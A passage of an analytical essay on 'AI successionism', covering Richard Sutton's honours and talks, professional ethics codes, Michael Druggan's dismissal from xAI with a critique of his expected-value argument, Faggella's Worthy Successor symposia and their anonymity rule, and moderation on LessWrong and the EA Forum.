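Sutton had received many honours before he became well known for these opinions. He is a fellow of the Royal Society of London, the Royal Society of Canada and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and in 2018 the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association gave him a lifetime achievement award. In September 2023, two months after the succession talk, his institute announced a partnership between him and Keen Technologies, which the programmer John Carmack founded to develop artificial general intelligence.

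The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Sutton and Barto the Turing Award 20 months after the talk, for their work on reinforcement learning. The ACM could defend its choice as the Texas Academy of Science defended its choice of Pianka, but the prize would still lend weight to Sutton's opinions. The Shanghai government headed its report of his 2025 speech "AI fear exaggerated: Turing Award winner Richard Sutton". His work on reinforcement learning gave him no particular expertise in whether people fear AI too much, let alone whether humanity should make way for it. He might agree, since he said "There are no authorities in science" in *TURING AWARD WINNER Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with Cam Linke* (2025), which his institute published in the month of the award.

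Invitations continued after the award. These are some of his public appearances:

| Date | Occasion | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Upper Bound, his institute's annual conference in Edmonton | Learning from experience, and an "age of design" |
| 2025 | Keynote at the Reinforcement Learning Conference, University of Alberta | A design for superintelligence |
| September 2025 | Inclusion Conference, Shanghai | Scientific trends, the politics of AI and its philosophical significance |
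| December 2025 | Public talk at Harvey Mudd College, California | The limits of current AI |
| February 2026 | AI for Science event, University of California, Los Angeles | The future of AI |

Some of these hosts mainly wanted his technical views. Harvey Mudd College's *Thoughts on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advertised a talk on why AI systems should learn from their own experience and not only from human data. At the Reinforcement Learning Conference, according to notes by the blogger galtay, Sutton opened by saying that superintelligent agents were coming and would be good for the world, then turned to the learning algorithms they would need. The hosts in Los Angeles were probably not surprised by his philosophy, since his abstract called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and something to embrace with courage and pride. Sutton has also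 been a guest on a podcast about what should follow humanity. Faggella named the episode, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, after one of Sutton's themes.

There appears to be no public record of anyone trying to strip Sutton of an honour or cancel one of his talks, though people may have complained in private. The public criticism consists of a small number of replies.

Park and Tegmark came closest to calling for a sanction. They described Sutton as a "particularly egregious" example of a collaborator with AI, and observed that he had been given a partnership with Keen "instead of being shunned". Their paper contains a mathematical model of why people who face a common threat from AI fail to unite against it. Each member of a pro-human movement can pay a cost *c* to make the movement more united, which raises its chance of winning from *q*₀ to *q*₁. If the movement wins, the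 member receives a benefit *b* in every later period, discounted at a rate *r*. The member refuses to pay when

(1 / (e^*r* − 1)) × (*b* / *c*) × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) < 1.

A "collaborationist" is someone who believes that a human victory would leave them worse off, so for them *b* is negative. The left side is then negative too, and they refuse however small the cost is. In the model, every member can also veto greater unity, so a single collaborationist can block it.

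Real communities do not work this way, which weakens the argument for shunning. AI researchers who want safety rules can sign a statement or lobby a government without Sutton's agreement. The model also contains no term for the effect of shunning, so it cannot show whether shunning would do more good than harm. As evidence that moral criticism works, Park and Tegmark cite Prosecraft, a website that analysed some 25,000 books. Its developer closed it after authors protested that he had used their work without consent. That protest stopped an activity, but shunning Sutton would not shut down a comparable product, and he might not give up an unpopular view he has held for a decade.

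In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called the views of Sutton and others "deeply alarming" and said that many such thinkers confuse evolution with progress. People need not welcome an outcome just because evolution tends towards it, and Hendrycks thinks they should try to influence the process. This objection works against any step from "succession is inevitable" to "succession is good". It works less well against Sutton's claim that designed minds would be valuable in themselves, which someone could believe even if succession were unlikely.

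At the Toronto conference, Sutton spoke first and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, responded, with the institute's director, Gillian Hadfield, moderating. Agüera y Arcas agreed with much of what Sutton said but objected to treating intelligence as a matter of dominance. He argued that history offers virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is an odd claim, given how many species humans have driven to extinction, and it was aimed as much at people who fear AI as at Sutton. But it led Sutton to say that he wanted to avoid dominance, which is useful to know because he predicts that the most intelligent beings will end up with the power. The speakers also agreed that history contains unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter, which cast doubt on whether the outcome Sutton predicts is inevitable.

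This format has an advantage over both an unanswered keynote and a cancelled one, because the audience hears the view from someone who holds it and the speaker has to clarify what he means. However, Agüera y Arcas shared many of Sutton's premises. A respondent who thought humanity should never give up control would have tested them harder.

### The ACM's code of ethics

Critics who wanted more than a debate could turn to the ACM's Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, which the association adopted in its present form in 2018. Its first principle is that computing professionals should "contribute to society and to human well-being". The second is that they should avoid harm, and a later one, addressed to leaders, is that people should be the central concern of computing.

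Sutton's philosophy conflicts with these principles. He invited Patel to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe", whereas the whole code is based on the assumption that computing exists for people's benefit. If the ACM required its members to believe in the code, he would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

But the code mostly governs what professionals do. Its harm principle gives examples such as unjustified injury, destruction of information, and damage to property or the environment, and a person who gives a talk has not yet harmed anyone in that sense. Professionals are also asked to help improve the code's principles, which they could hardly do without being allowed to argue that one of them is mistaken. For instance, a member might argue that the code should protect the wellbeing of all sentient beings, not only humans.

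The best argument that Sutton has breached the ACM's code would start from its principle that professionals should promote the code. Sutton promotes succession, which is at odds with it, and he does so as a senior figure whom students admire. But if the ACM accepted this argument, members who design weapons or argue that privacy is overrated would be open to the same complaint.

The code treats conduct differently. It requires professionals to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess those risks frequently as people use it, or not deploy it. An ACM member who deliberately released an AI that nobody could control would violate this provision, whether he did it to replace humanity or to beat a competitor. The employee who releases a system in defiance of a public vote would also violate it,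 and a complaint against him would not need to mention his philosophy.

Anyone who believes that a member has broken the code can report it to the ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics. The committee considers whether the alleged behaviour would be a violation, and the accused member can respond. The ACM can then impose a penalty, up to loss of membership, though this would not take away Sutton's professorship or his job at Keen. The ACM does not normally publicise complaints, so the lack of any known case against Sutton does not prove that nobody has filed one.

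Several of the ACM's special interest groups also ask people who support an award candidate to state that, as far as they know, the candidate has committed no action that violates the code. The word "action" suggests that the statement, like the code itself, concerns conduct rather than opinions. A supporter of Sutton could sign it honestly while disagreeing with everything he has said about succession.

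The ACM has already faced a dispute over a laureate's opinions. In 2021 computer scientists signed an open letter objecting to Jeffrey Ullman's Turing Award because of what he wrote to and about Iranian students who asked him for help with admission to Stanford. The ACM let the award stand. The signatories had a better case under the ACM's code than Sutton's critics would have, since the code forbids discrimination and Ullman sent his messages to identifiable people. Sutton's remarks concern all humans, and he has not denied anyone a place or a fair hearing because they are human.

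### AAAI and NeurIPS

AAAI, which made Sutton a fellow, adapted its code of ethics from the ACM's and kept the principle about society and human wellbeing. The AAAI code refers specifically to AI professionals, so a critic would not have to show that a talk about AI succession concerns their work. The analysis is otherwise the same as for the ACM's code. The AAAI code covers how members build and use AI systems, and a talk in favour of succession would breach it only if AAAI treated disagreement with a principle as a violation.

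The rules of the large machine learning conferences concern how participants treat one another. NeurIPS, one of the biggest, has a code of conduct that applies to everyone who takes part, including speakers and sponsors. It describes "freedom of thought and expression" and respectful scientific debate as central to the conference. It prohibits harassment, bullying, discrimination, threats and disruption of talks, and the organisers can remove people who break it. A speaker who argued calmly that AI should succeed humanity would comply with the code. He would break it if he told a particular member of the audience that she deserved to die, and an opponent would break it by shouting him down.

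A threat tells people that the speaker or his allies intend to hurt them. Sutton predicts humanity's replacement, welcomes it and says it should be voluntary, so his talk is not a threat against everyone in the room, though a critic might call it one. If organisers treated it as a threat, they would also have to decide what to do about speakers who defend autonomous weapons, some of whom want particular people dead.

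NeurIPS has a separate code of ethics for submitted research. Authors must consider whether others could foreseeably use their work to injure or kill people, and the conference does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Anyone who wants a conference to take a position on human replacement could use that last rule as a model, since it depends on the purpose of the research. Organisers could refuse papers whose primary goal is to help AI displace humanity. Such a rule would rarely apply, because a successionist's paper on reinforcement learning may contain the same algorithm and experiments as anyone else's.

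## The xAI engineer dismissed over a post

Michael Druggan, an engineer at xAI, lost his job in 2025 after posting on the social network X in defense of a view close to Sutton's. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok and owns X. Druggan lacked Sutton's standing, and his employer controlled his salary and his access to its models.

### What Druggan wrote

TechIssuesToday, a technology news site, published the fullest account. Druggan belonged to what he called the "worthy successor" movement, using Faggella's term. In one exchange, another user wrote, "I would prefer my child to live", apparently imagining a choice between the child and a superior AI. Druggan answered, "Selfish tbh" (to be honest). The reply is no longer on X, but a screenshot preserves it.

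He gave his reasons in a longer post, though it is unclear whether he wrote it before or after the reply. He supposed that a future AI could have "10^100 times the moral significance of a human". In that case, he wrote, "doing anything to prevent it from existing would be extremely selfish of me". He said this would be true even if the AI threatened him or the people he cared about most.

Druggan then announced on X that he had left xAI because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". After people attacked him, he said he was not "anti-human" and did not want extinction. He argued that a being's moral significance depends on its intelligence and emotion, not its DNA. He still thought that creating superintelligence was "worth the risk", even if it threatened humanity.

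All this probably happened in July 2025. TechIssuesToday places the dismissal soon after xAI apologised for antisemitic posts by Grok, and *X lost its CEO, but it hasn't lost Musk* (Albergotti, 2025) dates those posts to the week of 11 July.

The stated reason for the dismissal comes from Druggan alone, since xAI does not appear to have explained it publicly. Outsiders cannot tell which post the company objected to, whether a manager had warned him, or whether the company had other complaints about him. PupuWeb's *Could AI's Wild Ethics Debate at xAI Impact Your Job Security?* reports that Musk replied to the news with "Philosophical disagreements", but it gives neither a date nor a source, so it is weak evidence. If Musk did write this, he confirmed Druggan's account of the cause but did not say who made the decision or whether Druggan had broken a rule.

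On Reddit, a post criticising Druggan received more than 200 upvotes. Commenters said that 10% of AI researchers think human extinction might be acceptable if AI is superior. That figure matches Critch's estimate, which PupuWeb repeats as a "reported minority" without naming him.

### The argument from 10^100

Druggan's conclusion depends heavily on his number. Suppose that creating the AI would certainly kill everyone now alive, about 8.3 billion people. Suppose also that the AI has a probability *p* of being worth *V* human lives, and is otherwise worth nothing. Someone who wants to maximise expected value, meaning the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, would create it if

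*p* × *V* > 8.3 × 10^9.

The table shows how likely the AI must be to have the supposed worth before creating it comes out ahead.

| Worth of the AI, in human lives | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| 10^9 | None is high enough |
| 10^10 | 83% |
| 10^12 | 0.83% |
| 10^100 | About 1 in 10^90 |

With Druggan's number, a person who was almost certain that the AI would be worthless would still have to create it and let everyone die. Even if extinction also prevented 10^50 future lives, a 1 in 10^50 chance that Druggan's number was right would be enough.

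Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow, and however much you doubt him, he can name a reward big enough to outweigh your doubt. Most people conclude that they should keep the wallet and that the calculation is wrong somewhere. Druggan's critics could also reply that if an AI could matter 10^100 times as much as a human, it could perhaps suffer 10^100 times as much, and by the same calculation, creating it would be wrong.

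Druggan's number is also implausible on his own account of what gives a being moral significance. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. An AI made from all of them would need the significance of 10^20 people for every atom, and it is hard to see how any amount of intelligence or emotion could give it that much. If he meant the number only as an illustration and would accept a more modest one, the probability matters again, and he would need evidence about what the AI would be like.

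The argument also needs three moral premises:

- One can add up moral significance on a single scale, so that one being's great worth can compensate for other beings' deaths. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be killed will reject this.
- A being that would matter a great deal has a claim to be created. Someone could agree that an existing AI with feelings deserved good treatment, and still deny that anyone wrongs an AI by never building it. Parents do not wrong the children they decide not to have.
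- Favouring one's own child over a more significant stranger is selfish. Most people think parents may do this, and some think they must. Druggan at least accepted the same risk for himself and the people he loved, but he had no authority to accept it on behalf of someone else's child.

A person who accepts all of these premises still doesn't have to want superintelligence soon. Suppose fifty more years of safety research would raise the chance of getting a worthy AI from 10% to 11%. On Druggan's scale, that one percentage point is worth 10^98 human lives, far more than anything lost by waiting. Druggan would have to support the delay, and it would be selfish of him to hurry just to see the result.

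### What kind of statement it was

In the long post, Druggan mainly expresses a willingness to accept human replacement, the second of the five kinds of statement, and only if the AI matters vastly more than people do. This is compatible with his later denial, because people often accept outcomes they do not want. But when he called another person selfish for preferring a child's life, he was also telling people that they ought not to resist. That is a mild and conditional form of the fourth kind, urging others to help bring replacement about. Nothing in the reported posts suggests the fifth kind, working towards replacement without other people's consent.

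His phrase "worth the risk" is less distinctive than it sounds. Many people who build advanced AI think that it might kill everyone and that they should build it anyway, usually because they hope it will benefit humans. Musk has said something similar, according to a reader's comment on the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The comment quotes him as saying that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it were not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk also questioned what purpose people would serve once machines did all the work, according to Fortune (2025). Unlike Druggan, he did not say that anyone had a duty to let the AI exist.

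### What a private employer in California may do

xAI has its headquarters in Palo Alto, so California law probably governed Druggan's job. Under the state's Labor Code, either side can end a job that has no fixed term at any time. This is employment at will, and it means that the employer does not need a good reason, or any reason, unless a contract says otherwise. An employer may still not dismiss someone for a reason that the law forbids.

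The law most relevant to Druggan protects employees' political activity. Section 1101 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to have a rule or policy that controls employees' political activities, and section 1102 forbids them to control those activities by threatening dismissal. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that political activity includes supporting a cause and acting to persuade others to accept it, as well as taking part in parties and elections. The court applied this to people who were openly gay and campaigned for equal treatment.

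Druggan could argue that the worthy successor movement is such a cause and that he was promoting it. Governments are debating whether to restrict advanced AI, so a claim that it is selfish to prevent a superior AI from existing has obvious political implications. xAI could answer that he had stated a moral opinion about a hypothetical machine and had not asked anyone to support or oppose a law. It could also say that one dismissal is not a policy, or that it acted because he embarrassed the company by insulting a parent. xAI would probably have the stronger argument, but the outcome is uncertain. A post urging people to vote against an AI safety bill would have had a stronger claim to protection, even if Druggan had written it for the same philosophical reasons.

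Other California laws would help him less. The state's Labor Commissioner can pursue claims for wages that employees lose because of lawful conduct outside work, but the courts have held that this provision creates no new right to keep a job. State law also forbids discrimination based on religious creed, but in 2002 a California appeal court decided that a strict vegan's belief in the moral worth of animals was not a religious creed. A claim based on Druggan's belief in the moral worth of possible AIs would face the same difficulty.

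### Musk's promise and xAI's other departures

Two years earlier, in August 2023, Musk had made an offer that seemed to cover this kind of case. He said he would pay the legal bills, with "no limit", of anyone "unfairly treated" by their employer for posting or liking something on his platform. X paid for at least one such lawsuit, which the actress Gina Carano brought against Disney in 2024 after it dropped her from a television series over her posts. She relied partly on the same California provisions about political activity, but the parties settled in August 2025, so that argument never went to trial.

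PupuWeb says that Musk did not intervene for Druggan. Musk's promise covered only unfair treatment, so he could say that the dismissal was fair. He would then be deciding whether his own company had behaved unfairly, and no employee could rely on such a promise.

Druggan's dismissal does not show that AI companies, or even xAI, reject successionism. In February 2025 xAI told another engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, to delete a post unrelated to successionism or lose his job, and he resigned. The post was his personal ranking of AI models for writing code. As Windows Central reported, he placed the unreleased Grok 3 below several OpenAI models and marked its position as still to be determined. According to Futurism, he found it "very disappointing" that a company claiming to champion free speech would do this over a clearly labelled opinion. Musk's public comment on the dispute was "That's weird".

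Sulaiman Ghori left xAI in January 2026, within about a week of a podcast in which he described how the company used temporary land leases to get permits faster. IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* reports that many people believe xAI dismissed him for his candour, but this is speculation. De Kraker's case is better documented and had nothing to do with human replacement. xAI may simply have little patience with employees who attract unwelcome attention, and Druggan attracted it in the same month as Grok's antisemitic posts.

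Another former employee, Devin Kim, alleges that xAI fired him for the opposite reason, because he raised safety concerns about Grok. Kim joined in 2024, rose to a leadership position, and sued in a California state court in June 2026. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim says that Musk expected xAI to test Grok properly, but that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those directions and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim wanted. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that the company fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned safety presentation to its leaders.

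These are allegations. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to Reuters. Ba had led AI safety at xAI, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026), and announced his departure in February 2026, four months before the lawsuit.

Kim has a clearer legal route than Druggan, who had reported nothing unlawful. California forbids employers from retaliating against employees who tell a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Kim's lawsuit therefore claims that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. If Kim proves his case, then about two months after dismissing Druggan, who thought superintelligence was worth a risk to humanity, xAI dismissed an engineer who wanted it to take such risks more seriously.

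### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Musk has often presented himself as humanity's defender. In April 2026 he testified that Page had called him a "speciesist for being pro-human", according to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. Some readers were therefore surprised when he called the spread of superintelligence a success for a "biological bootloader" in an October 2026 post.

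Several critics read it as an endorsement of replacement. Torres quotes Marcus concluding that Musk is "ready to replace humans with machines" and Miller concluding that "His endgame is finally clear". Dean Ball, who works at xAI's competitor OpenAI, took Musk to be claiming that people are building a "successor species". Ball added that Musk had recently suggested that AI models might be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. That suggestion doesn't by itself mean that Musk wants AIs to replace people.

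The post's history allows a milder reading. Musk was responding to a user who had written that he was already calling the technology "SI" in 2014. In August of that year, Musk had said he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. He was objecting then to humans being only a bootloader. He might still want them to survive and flourish, and see spreading superintelligence as a further achievement to be proud of.

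However, in 2014 he described the bootloader's role with regret, and in 2026 he called it a success without saying what would become of the people. The change of tone supports the critics somewhat, but it doesn't show that he prefers a future without humans. They could settle the matter by asking him whether it would still be a success if humanity died out.

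## The Worthy Successor meetings and their rule on naming attendees

About two months after xAI parted with Druggan, people from the company attended a private symposium on the idea he had defended. Daniel Faggella organised it in New York in September 2025, after holding a similar one in San Francisco that June. Outsiders do not know who the xAI people were or whether their employer knew they were there. A reporter could attend only if she agreed to quote nobody by name except the keynote speakers.

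### The two symposia

About 100 guests met on a Sunday afternoon in a $30 million San Francisco mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Kylie Robison described the event for Wired, and the Center for Genetics and Society reposted the opening of her article. Faggella told her in his invitation that the event was about a "posthuman transition" and not about "AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

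Robison reported three talks, the last by Faggella. Ginevera Davis, a writer, doubted that anyone could translate human values into AI and proposed building systems that would look for more universal values. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned that building AI without understanding consciousness is a gamble, because people might enslave a machine that can suffer or trust one that can't. His warning would have fit in at an ordinary AI safety conference.

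According to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, Faggella said on LinkedIn that his guests included founders of AI companies valued at $100 million to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". He had an interest in making the gathering sound important, and nobody appears to have published a guest list.

Sigal Samuel attended the New York symposium, an invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences, and wrote about it eight months later in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel did not name the think tanks or say how many people attended.

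Some attendees opposed the whole idea. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella, the organiser, called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Faggella was guessing, though the audience did applaud his own talk loudly.

Afterwards a couple of dozen people went for drinks on a hotel balcony. Vox reported that some wanted to enhance human beings or merge them with machines, while others wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind. A biologist suggested asking AI to work out the best way to merge with humans and then letting it control both its own evolution and humanity's. He accepted that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving,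 because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

Samuel concluded that successionism is becoming highly influential. The guest list is weak evidence for this, since she did not say how many people came from each company, how senior they were or what they thought. The researcher's remark shows that at least one employee of a major AI company accepts human extinction. The biologist's plan sounds milder but is arguably more troubling, because he expected many people to be left out of a change they had not chosen.

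### Faggella's standard for a successor

Faggella's definition of a worthy successor depends on what "you would gladly prefer", but he doesn't say clearly who "you" are. If one person's preference is enough, an AI could qualify as soon as someone like Druggan approved of it. If everyone has to agree, a single objector could stop any AI from qualifying.

In his San Francisco talk, as Robison reported it, Faggella said that a successor must have consciousness and "autopoiesis", by which he means the ability to evolve and generate new kinds of experience. There is no accepted test for consciousness in machines, and a language model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. People might therefore hand the future to an AI that experiences nothing, which would be a disaster by Faggella's own standard.

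In New York, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have forms of bliss that people cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't humanity let it? He had explained his reasoning after a 2024 conference in Panama, in an interview published by the technology journalist John Koetsier (Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*). He argued that experience became richer as life developed from "wiggling" amino acids to fish with legs and then to people, and he sees no reason for that to stop with humans.

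The history Faggella describes does not support replacing anyone. Amino acids had no interests, so they lost nothing when more complex life came along, but people have a great deal to lose. Conscious AIs could also live alongside humanity, so even if they would be enormously valuable, he would need a further argument to show that they should replace it.

His advice for the near future is much more cautious. He sorts opinions about AI on a grid with three goals and three ways of pursuing them. The goals are "preservation", where nobody builds anything beyond humanity; "progression", where AI mostly serves people, who may enhance themselves; and "ascension", where intelligence goes beyond humanity. People can pursue each goal through strict national and international control, through the kind of collaboration that treaties and the United Nations already provide, or through open development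 without regulation.

Faggella placed himself at collaborative ascension. But he told Koetsier that it might make sense to stay for a while at collaborative progression, where he placed Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now worries about its dangers. He did not expect a worthy successor to appear automatically if companies ran the first thing resembling strong AI on enough chips. He thought the world would need coordination and forethought to avoid a reckless arms race. He also told Wired that his event was, if anything, an argument for slowing AI down.

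He is therefore closer on immediate policy to many people who fear replacement than to Sutton, who tells audiences to embrace succession and opposes central control. A community that assumed every successionist wanted to build AI as fast as possible would misjudge him. He could work with safety advocates to slow the race, but they should know what he wants the extra time for, because any who want AI to remain a tool permanently would be helping to prepare for something they oppose.

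### What the rule protects and what it costs

Samuel's condition was looser than the Chatham House rule, under which she could not have named the keynote speakers or listed some of the attendees' employers. She could quote the researcher's remark as long as she did not identify him.

He had good reason to want this protection, since Druggan said he had lost his job over similar opinions. Without it, he might have said something blander or stayed home, and Vox's readers would have learned less about what people in the industry think. The rule also protects guests who came out of curiosity or to disagree. Some readers of a published guest list would have treated everyone on it as a supporter of extinction, and strangers sent death threats to a student who had praised Pianka's speech on her blog.

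However, readers cannot tell what the researcher does. He might train frontier models, help decide whether they are safe to release, or work on an unrelated product, and his opinion matters much more in some of these jobs than in others. As Qureshi summarises Sun's argument, so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs may affect decisions for the whole of civilisation. The researcher's employer cannot consider moving him to other duties if it doesn't know who he is, and colleagues who would be horrified by his remark come under suspicion too.

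Anonymity also makes a quotation harder to check. When Mims accused Pianka of advocating mass death, Pianka could publish his own text, and others could compare the accusation with recordings. The researcher on the balcony could not publicly dispute a misquotation without identifying himself, and outsiders cannot ask him whether he would choose a future without humans or only found some comfort in the thought of one.

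The rule is hard to reconcile with Faggella's view of politics. He expects a "political singularity", when the public realises that no political question matters more than whether to create an AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions. *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor*, by the podcasters Wood and Chace, describes the idea. If he is right, voters will need to know what the people building AI want from it. They learn little about that from a private meeting of laboratory staff and policy advisers, even with a reporter present.

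Organisers could keep much of the candour while giving the public more information. They could let reporters describe the kind of work a speaker does, though in a group of 100 people reporters might have to leave out his employer to avoid identifying him. They could also ask attendees afterwards whether they were willing to go on the record, and poll them anonymously and publish the results. People who advise governments have a weaker claim to anonymity than junior researchers, because the public has a stronger interest in knowing what they recommend and why.

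Many people already discuss the subject under their own names on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory. Its series on worthy successors had reached thirty interviews with the episode featuring Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, believes humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. Faggella says in *Martin Rees* that Rees thinks the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a more diverse future, not to lose the species. Richard Ngo, who spent long periods at OpenAI and DeepMind according to Faggella's introduction in *Richard Ngo*, discussed a range of good posthuman futures.

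In *Joe Carlsmith*, Faggella writes that Carlsmith, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, appeared "in his personal capacity". Like anonymity, this disclaimer helps keep his opinions from being attributed to his employer, but it does not stop an employer from punishing him. A retired president of the Royal Society has much less to fear from speaking openly than an engineer at a frontier laboratory, so named interviews cannot entirely replace confidential meetings.

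### Whether incentives keep the laboratories quiet

Futurism reports that Faggella told Wired he held the San Francisco event because the big laboratories know AGI will probably end humanity, but their incentives keep them from discussing it. A company that is raising money, hiring staff and trying to avoid regulation does have reasons to keep quiet about such a belief.

But people at the laboratories have talked publicly about extinction. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hubinger has voiced his fears while working at Anthropic. Faggella's claim is more convincing if it concerns people who would welcome replacement, because a company can present a warning about extinction as a sign of responsibility but would struggle to present an employee's approval of extinction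 that way.

In the interview with Koetsier, Faggella gave another explanation for silence. He has interviewed nearly 1,000 AI leaders, mostly about business uses of the technology, and found that few wanted to discuss what might come after humanity. He thought some might see it as science fiction, and that people with families find it hard to face because they want to believe their children will still be enjoying the family's lake house in 25 years. Bengio told Faggella that he had resisted the thought that his life's work might help end humanity.

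These explanations call for different responses. Confidentiality helps people who have an opinion but are afraid to share it. It does little for people who have avoided thinking about the question and may need an ordinary public debate to start.

### What a host takes on

An institution that provides a room does not necessarily support what people say in it. Its responsibility depends on what else it contributed.

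| Arrangement | What the host chooses | What it should be ready to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Rented room | The tenant and the terms of hire | Safety, lawful use, and how the tenant uses its name |
| Co-sponsored event | Some or all of the programme, with a partner | The range of speakers and any confidentiality rule, as well as the above |
| Invited lecture | The speaker, and usually the format | Why this person is worth hearing, and whether the audience can reply |

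In 2017, a group led by the white nationalist Richard Spencer asked to rent a hall at the University of Florida. The university refused at first, citing the risk of violence, but gave way when it faced legal action. Its president told students that Spencer's group was renting the hall and that nobody at the university had invited him, condemned his views and urged students to stay away. The university still spent more than $500,000 on security. As a public institution, it had limited freedom under the First Amendment to turn him away. A private body such as the New York Academy of Sciences has more freedom to choose its tenants.

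Vox names Faggella as the organiser of the New York meeting and says only that it took place at the Academy. The Academy may have rented him a room, lent him one or helped with the event. It appears to have made no public statement about the meeting. *Sparking Scientific Connections at the 2025 Blavatnik Science Symposium* (Murthy, 2025), an article on the Academy's website, describes a gathering held two months before Faggella's as "hosted by" the Academy. The lack of a similar article about Faggella's symposium is consistent with a simple rental, but an institution might also say nothing about an event it regretted sponsoring.

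If the Academy only rented out a room, it had little duty to the public beyond saying so. Saying so would still have been useful, because a meeting at an academy of sciences sounds more authoritative than one in a private mansion. The Academy could also have stopped Faggella from using its name to suggest approval, without asking him to change his talk.

If the scientific society co-sponsored the symposium, it should have asked who would argue against the premise and whether one dissenter was enough. It would also have shared responsibility for the rule on naming attendees. A society that only rents out a venue isn't responsible for the confidentiality of a meeting held there, but one that puts its name on an event should at least publish the programme and the speakers' names.

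Inviting someone to lecture shows more clearly that the host thinks the speaker deserves attention, though it doesn't show that the host agrees with him. The University of Toronto conference gave Sutton a respondent, which is a good model for a lecture by Faggella. A respondent could ask Faggella whose preference decides when a successor is worthy, and what would happen to the people who said no.

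## LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum: argument, moderation and stigma

AI safety researchers do much of their informal writing on two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. LessWrong dates from 2009 and covers reasoning and AI. The EA Forum serves a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Anyone on these forums can respond to a member who expresses support for human replacement, and members of both have argued at length about replacement and how to treat its supporters.

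### Votes, moderators and written norms

Members of both forums vote on each other's writing, and the votes count towards the author's karma score. On the EA Forum, newer posts and posts with more karma appear higher on the front page. Comments also have a separate agreement vote, which the EA Forum copied from LessWrong and which does not affect the author's karma. A reader can therefore upvote a comment that carefully defends successionism while recording disagreement with it.

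In its written norms, the EA Forum asks people to be kind, relevant and honest. Moderators may delete needless rudeness and ban people for it, but describe themselves as "pretty light on moderation". In a statement of principles, the EA Forum team warns that over-moderation can be dangerous if users start to fear being banned for reasons they can't understand.

Most of these norms govern how members argue, but a few restrict what they can say, including bans on hate speech based on identity and on revealing the real names of anonymous users. A post arguing that AI should replace humanity would probably not count as hate speech, because it does not single out a group of people, but it would if it argued that one nationality should be replaced first.

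LessWrong is stricter with newcomers. It describes itself to them as somewhere between a forum and a university or academic journal, and describes a first post as a bit like an application. Moderators check each new user's first comment before anyone else can see it. New users may then write only three comments a day and one post a week until they gain karma. When the team began checking comments more thoroughly, it rejected about nine a day and found two or three from fairly new users that met its standard.

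Some of LessWrong's standards depend partly on content. *lw team is adjusting moderation policy* includes a draft explanation for rejected authors, which lists failure to build on objections that are well known on the site as a reason for rejection. A newcomer who argued that AI deserves the future simply because it will be more intelligent might be rejected for this reason. An equally careless attack on successionism should be rejected too, but moderators who agree with its conclusion may be slower to notice the gaps.

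Established users can also be banned for how they argue. In August 2025, Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head administrator, banned Said Achmiz, a long-standing member, for three years in a dispute unrelated to human replacement. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to teach Achmiz to be a good commenter. The audio version of his explanation runs for more than 50 minutes (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2025). According to LessWrong, the site also keeps a public log of bans and deletions. A 2026 reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, argues that the ban contradicts the site's stated values and praises Achmiz as the critic to have at hand when people might be fooling themselves.

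### Kulveit's explanation of why the view spreads

In October 2025 Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, published *The Memetics of AI Successionism* on LessWrong. Memetics is the study of how ideas spread, by analogy with genes. Kulveit asked why people would pass successionism on, and set aside whether it is true.

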